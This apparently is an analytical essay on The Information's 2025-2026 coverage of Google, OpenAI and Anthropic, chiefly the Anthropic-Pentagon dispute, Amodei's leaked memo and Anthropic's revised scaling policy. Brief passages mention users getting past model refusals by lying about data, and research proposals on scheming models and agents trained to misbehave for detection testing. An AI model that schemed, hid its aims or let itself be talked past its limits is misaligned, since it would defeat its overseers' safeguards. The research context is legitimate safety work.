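In November 2025, Abram Brown recalled in The Information that Gemini still "looked like a disaster" in the spring of 2024. By November 2025, Google had released Gemini 3, which Palazzolo thought "well worth the wait and the hype". Brown titled his column "Maybe Google Does Win It All" and wrote that OpenAI "seems to have fallen behind".

Brown's best evidence was an OpenAI memo, obtained by Palazzolo and Woo, in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that Google's resurgence would mean "rough" vibes for a while. The story came out after Gemini 3, but Brown dated the memo to the previous month, before the release, so Altman was preparing his staff for a setback he expected. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported that Gemini later pushed OpenAI into a "code red" effort to keep up, and argued that Google's profits gave DeepMind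 an advantage over labs that have to raise money from investors.

ChatGPT was still far more popular than Gemini. Brown reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users. A monthly count includes people who use a product only once or twice, so the real gap was wider than 150 million. Google also had problems that its money had not solved. A month later, Woo's article on the chip shortage described executives struggling to agree on which products should get the available compute.

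In April 2026 The Information reported on another memo, in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin said he wanted the company to catch up in coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #165*, Google DeepMind's staff were using Claude at the time, while the rest of Google had only Gemini. In May The Information described Google as still trying to catch up on coding, though it was making progress with video and gaining consumers.

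Google changed DeepMind's leadership on 5 August. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis, who became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google announced the move under the headline *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the change to delayed models and several prominent departures. Both accounts had some basis. Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users, 46 percent more than Brown's figure nine months earlier.

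## How did it portray companies that promise safety while competing for money?

Anthropic faced two tests of its safety promises in the last week of February 2026. On 24 February it dropped a pledge to stop training its models if its safety work fell too far behind the models' abilities. Two days later it refused to let the American military use them without the limits Anthropic wanted. The Information's biggest story from that period was a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked OpenAI.

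### The Pentagon dispute and the memo

Anthropic wanted any contract with the Pentagon to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed before it would agree to a $200 million contract, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to give way. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026) quotes Amodei's answer on the Thursday, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

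OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to side with Anthropic. That Thursday he told his staff that OpenAI would push for the same limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On Friday, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal. It accepted the phrase "any lawful use", which Anthropic had rejected, and argued that the law already forbade domestic surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, challenged this argument by noting that the government has often said it may legally buy and analyse commercial data about Americans in bulk.

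Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that every military contractor would have to cut all commercial ties with the company. Businesses provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so a ban that broad could have done it enormous damage.

Within hours Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, and The Information published it in full on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model can't tell whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, and that users can often get past its refusals by lying about the data. He also wrote that the Pentagon had offered, late in the talks, to accept Anthropic's terms if the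 company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered the use Anthropic feared most.

Amodei also wrote in the memo that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic because, unlike Altman, it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". He called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch".

Some of the memo's criticism was out of date by the time it appeared. On 2 March OpenAI had already added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including through purchased personal data, and Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The change addressed the gap Amodei had described, which suggests he was right about the first version. Lawyers still worried that the word "deliberate" would allow surveillance the government could call incidental.

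Anthropic's investors were meanwhile pushing for calm. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Amodei had spoken with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were using their contacts in the administration to look for a way out of the dispute. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the dispute was "an ego and diplomacy problem". On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also confirmed that Anthropic had received the designation, but argued that the law limited it to the use of Claude within military contracts.

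### How The Information framed the dispute

Martin Peers wrote about the memo in The Information on the day it came out. He opened with a joke about whether Musk or Amodei hated Altman more, then argued that the memo mattered mainly because it would make a settlement harder. He acknowledged that Amodei had stated "the unvarnished truth", at least as Amodei saw it, but was more interested in how that would hurt Anthropic. He thought Amodei's best hope might be a "full-throated apology".

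That is a sensible way for an Anthropic investor to look at the memo, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's safeguards would work. The site's coverage wasn't only about the quarrel, though. Two days earlier, Erin Woo had written about OpenAI's side of the affair in The Information's *AI Agenda*, under the headline "The Loopholes in OpenAI's Pentagon Deal".

On 6 March four reporters, including Woo and Sri Muppidi, published a feature in The Information called "In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political". They described Anthropic's behaviour as part battle over principles and part grudge match. That seems fair, since the memo contained both. The summary under the headline went further, saying the memo had "derailed talks with the Pentagon".

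The timing only partly supports that. The original talks had failed and Hegseth had announced the designation before anyone outside Anthropic had seen the memo, so it could only have derailed a second round. On 5 March, the day after publication, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations with Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. After Amodei's apology, which mentioned "productive conversations", Michael wrote on X that there was no active negotiation. The memo may well have ended the second round, but Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" a week earlier, so it is not clear that a settlement was close.

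The feature's summary also said Anthropic might have "averted disaster" for its business. That was correct, since the Pentagon dropped its threat to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic and the company's revenue kept multiplying.

Rocket Drew's column of 9 March in The Information was more useful for judging the dispute itself, because he spoke to several lawyers with no part in the case. They told him that Anthropic had a good chance of overturning the designation. They said the laws on supply chain risk are meant for foreign companies and for sabotage or spying, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic. Drew added that the Pentagon had improved its chances by narrowing the ban.

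The lawyers have been right so far. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), a federal court found the Pentagon's measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues. But the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and when Anthropic later asked for a permanent injunction, Lawfare reported that a second case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

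Abram Brown's weekend newsletter of 7 March was headlined "Tech Finally Reaches a Red Line". "Red lines" was Amodei's term for the two uses he refused to allow, and "finally" implies that the industry should have refused something sooner. Yet the newsletter's list of contents described the same events as the week Anthropic "went to war with OpenAI and the Pentagon". By the end of the month, the dispute had become an aside in The Information, where Stephanie Palazzolo opened a column about Anthropic's server shortage by joking that the company had won new fans, "unless you're Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael".

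### Should it have published the whole memo?

Amodei often writes long essays to his staff, and they almost never leak. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (2026) could find only one other case, a note from the summer of 2025 about seeking investors in the Middle East. So Amodei had some reason to expect the memo to stay inside the company, even though more than 2,000 people received it.

The best argument for publishing the memo is that it dealt with public business, namely the terms on which the military may use AI and whether the government was punishing a company for its politics. It also contained details of the negotiations that Anthropic had not announced, such as the disputed phrase about bulk data. Publishing the full text let readers check what reporters had chosen to quote. A story made of excerpts would probably have kept the insults and cut the explanation of why a model can't enforce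 its own limits.

But Amodei had written to colleagues in the first hours of a crisis, and The Information published his words while he was trying to restart talks. If publication hurt those talks, it may also have deprived the public of the limits on surveillance that Anthropic was asking for. Executives also learn from leaks to tell their staff less. This is especially harmful at a company that asks its employees to trust its judgement about dangerous technology, because they can't question reasoning they never hear. The remarks about OpenAI's staff also embarrassed people who had done Anthropic no harm. Amodei's critics pointed out that many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

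Publishing a full text can also put the source at risk, because a company can send out copies with slightly different wording and see which one appears. Three weeks earlier, Palazzolo had written in The Information that OpenAI was using ChatGPT to look for leakers.

On balance, The Information was right to publish the memo. Reporting the contract details without the insults would have made Amodei look more measured than he was, when his investors were blaming his temperament for the dispute. The coverage also suggests some independence from sponsors, since the site's video show launched with sponsorship from Amazon, an Anthropic backer, and still ran a special episode on the memo.

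### Safety work as business news

Around 24 February, The Information's top homepage story was about a different Anthropic memo. Drew had obtained a list of ideas for the company's research fellows, many of them about "rogue" agents and "scheming" models, meaning AI systems that misbehave or hide their own aims. In one proposal, the fellows would train an agent to misbehave in certain circumstances. This is a common research method, because researchers who already know what is wrong with a model can check whether their tests detect it.

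Drew began with a more familiar worry, that someone could trick an AI agent into revealing a person's banking information. This gave business readers a reason to care, but it is a different problem from scheming, because a scheming model would be dangerous even without an attacker.

Accounts of the projects also became less precise as the story spread. CybersecAsia's *Leaked memo reveals AI firm’s research focus* (2026), which relays Drew's article, refers to nearly 50 "proposed" projects. The description of the video show on which The Information discussed the article calls them "50 research projects", as if Anthropic were already carrying them out. A list of proposals shows what Anthropic's researchers worry about, but not how much work the company pays for.

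A month later Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that Altman had given up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams. He told staff on 24 March that he wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". The reporters put the change in oversight in their first sentence, but the headline was "OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model". Spud was the code name for OpenAI's next major model. The next morning's AI Agenda called the change a "major reorg" and listed it beside Spud and the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app.

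The reorganisation shows which tasks Altman thought needed his personal attention, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI cared less about safety. A chief executive who spends most of his time with investors and suppliers may supervise safety badly, and the teams could do better under someone with more time and enough authority. An outlet that covers fundraising closely was well placed to notice Altman's priorities, and the article shows how business reporting can reveal something about safety that a company's safety documents would not.

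Such stories are a small part of what the site publishes. Its Anthropic page listed 13 articles from 26 March to 1 April, including pieces on SpaceX's share sale, Nvidia's stock price and Anthropic's plans to go public. Only one was mainly about keeping AI systems under control, and it covered companies developing "guardian" apps to stop rogue agents. One week is a small sample, and the page includes articles that barely concern Anthropic, but the mix is about what one would expect from a business publication.

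### The policy change that TIME reported first

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It was the first such framework published by an AI company, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. According to Semafor, the original policy meant Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be certain the model was safe.

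Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It replaced the switch with more flexible responses. It has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and their review by outsiders, and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, as well as an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic kept revising the policy and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

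TIME broke the story. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, had recently suggested that no AI company could slow development by itself without help from regulators.

Opinion on the change was divided. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its word. GovAI's argument is reasonable for promises in general, but this pledge was meant to bind Anthropic when keeping it became expensive, and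 competition is the most predictable reason for that.

AI Agenda led with a chip deal on 25 February and a robot-data start-up on 26 February. This isn't evidence that The Information's interest in money and leaks led it to overlook the new policy, because the site also publishes short news items and other newsletters. Being second doesn't show a lack of interest either, since TIME had an interview with Kaplan, which a company can grant to whichever outlet it likes. The Information's strength is in getting documents that companies want to keep private.

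There is still reason to expect The Information to be weak at covering changes to Anthropic's safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy is public, so anyone with patience can compare two versions without needing sources. A site that sells exclusives gains little from doing so, even when the change matters more than a leaked sales figure. Woo's column on the OpenAI contract shows that the site's reporters can read a text for loopholes, but the whole industry was already arguing about that deal.

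### Has commerce overtaken the mission?

Critics of Anthropic say its conduct doesn't match its warnings. Shakeel Hashim argued this in Transformer in early 2026, after Amodei published an essay predicting that "powerful AI" could arrive within one or two years and might bring catastrophe. Amodei asked first for laws requiring AI companies to be more transparent, with stricter rules to follow. Hashim objected that California took almost three years after the release of ChatGPT to pass a fairly light transparency law, so on Amodei's timeline the stricter rules would come too late. He added that Amodei warned about undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic, and that a public offering would weaken the company's governance.

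Anthropic argues that a lab has to be among the leaders to have any influence. If it stopped while others went on, the most advanced models would come from companies that worry less about safety, and governments and rivals would have less reason to listen to it. Kaplan's remark about competitors follows the same logic. But this argument can excuse almost any commercial decision, so it is convincing only if Anthropic sometimes gives up something valuable.

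Anthropic risked serious losses for its principles in the Pentagon dispute. The $200 million contract was only about 1 percent of its annualized revenue at the time, but Hegseth's first threat put far more at stake. In the same week, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training. It could have lost its place among the leading labs by keeping that promise. The two decisions are consistent with a company that will accept serious losses for its principles but won't accept falling behind its competitors. Neither the critics' account nor Anthropic's own fits both decisions perfectly.

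Safety can also be good for sales. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* argued that Anthropic's focus on safety was helping it win over big business. Claude also became the top free app in Apple's App Store during the Pentagon dispute. But business customers mostly want a model that is reliable and won't embarrass them. They have much less reason to pay for protection against the disasters described in Amodei's essay, which would mostly harm other people.

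The Information has tended to treat Anthropic's convictions as a matter of company culture. In August 2025 Palazzolo published a column in *AI Agenda* called "The Cult of Anthropic". In the summer of 2026 Cory Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati profiled Amodei under the headline "How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley". The religious language conveys how strongly people at the company believe in its mission, but it also makes their beliefs sound like faith, when some are predictions a reporter could test.

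The profile's reporting was better than its headline. It described a meeting where one of Anthropic's directors proposed a charm offensive, like those of Microsoft and Facebook in their boom years, to stress the good that AI could do in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to a person who was there. Anthropic then ran a television commercial during the World Cup that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, and spoke of the need to ask "hard questions" about AI. According to the profile, Amodei's style frustrated some investors, and the planned public offering would be a new test of it. The anecdote supports both views of the company, because Amodei rejected the advice that would have been easiest on investors, but Anthropic still bought advertising time during the World Cup.
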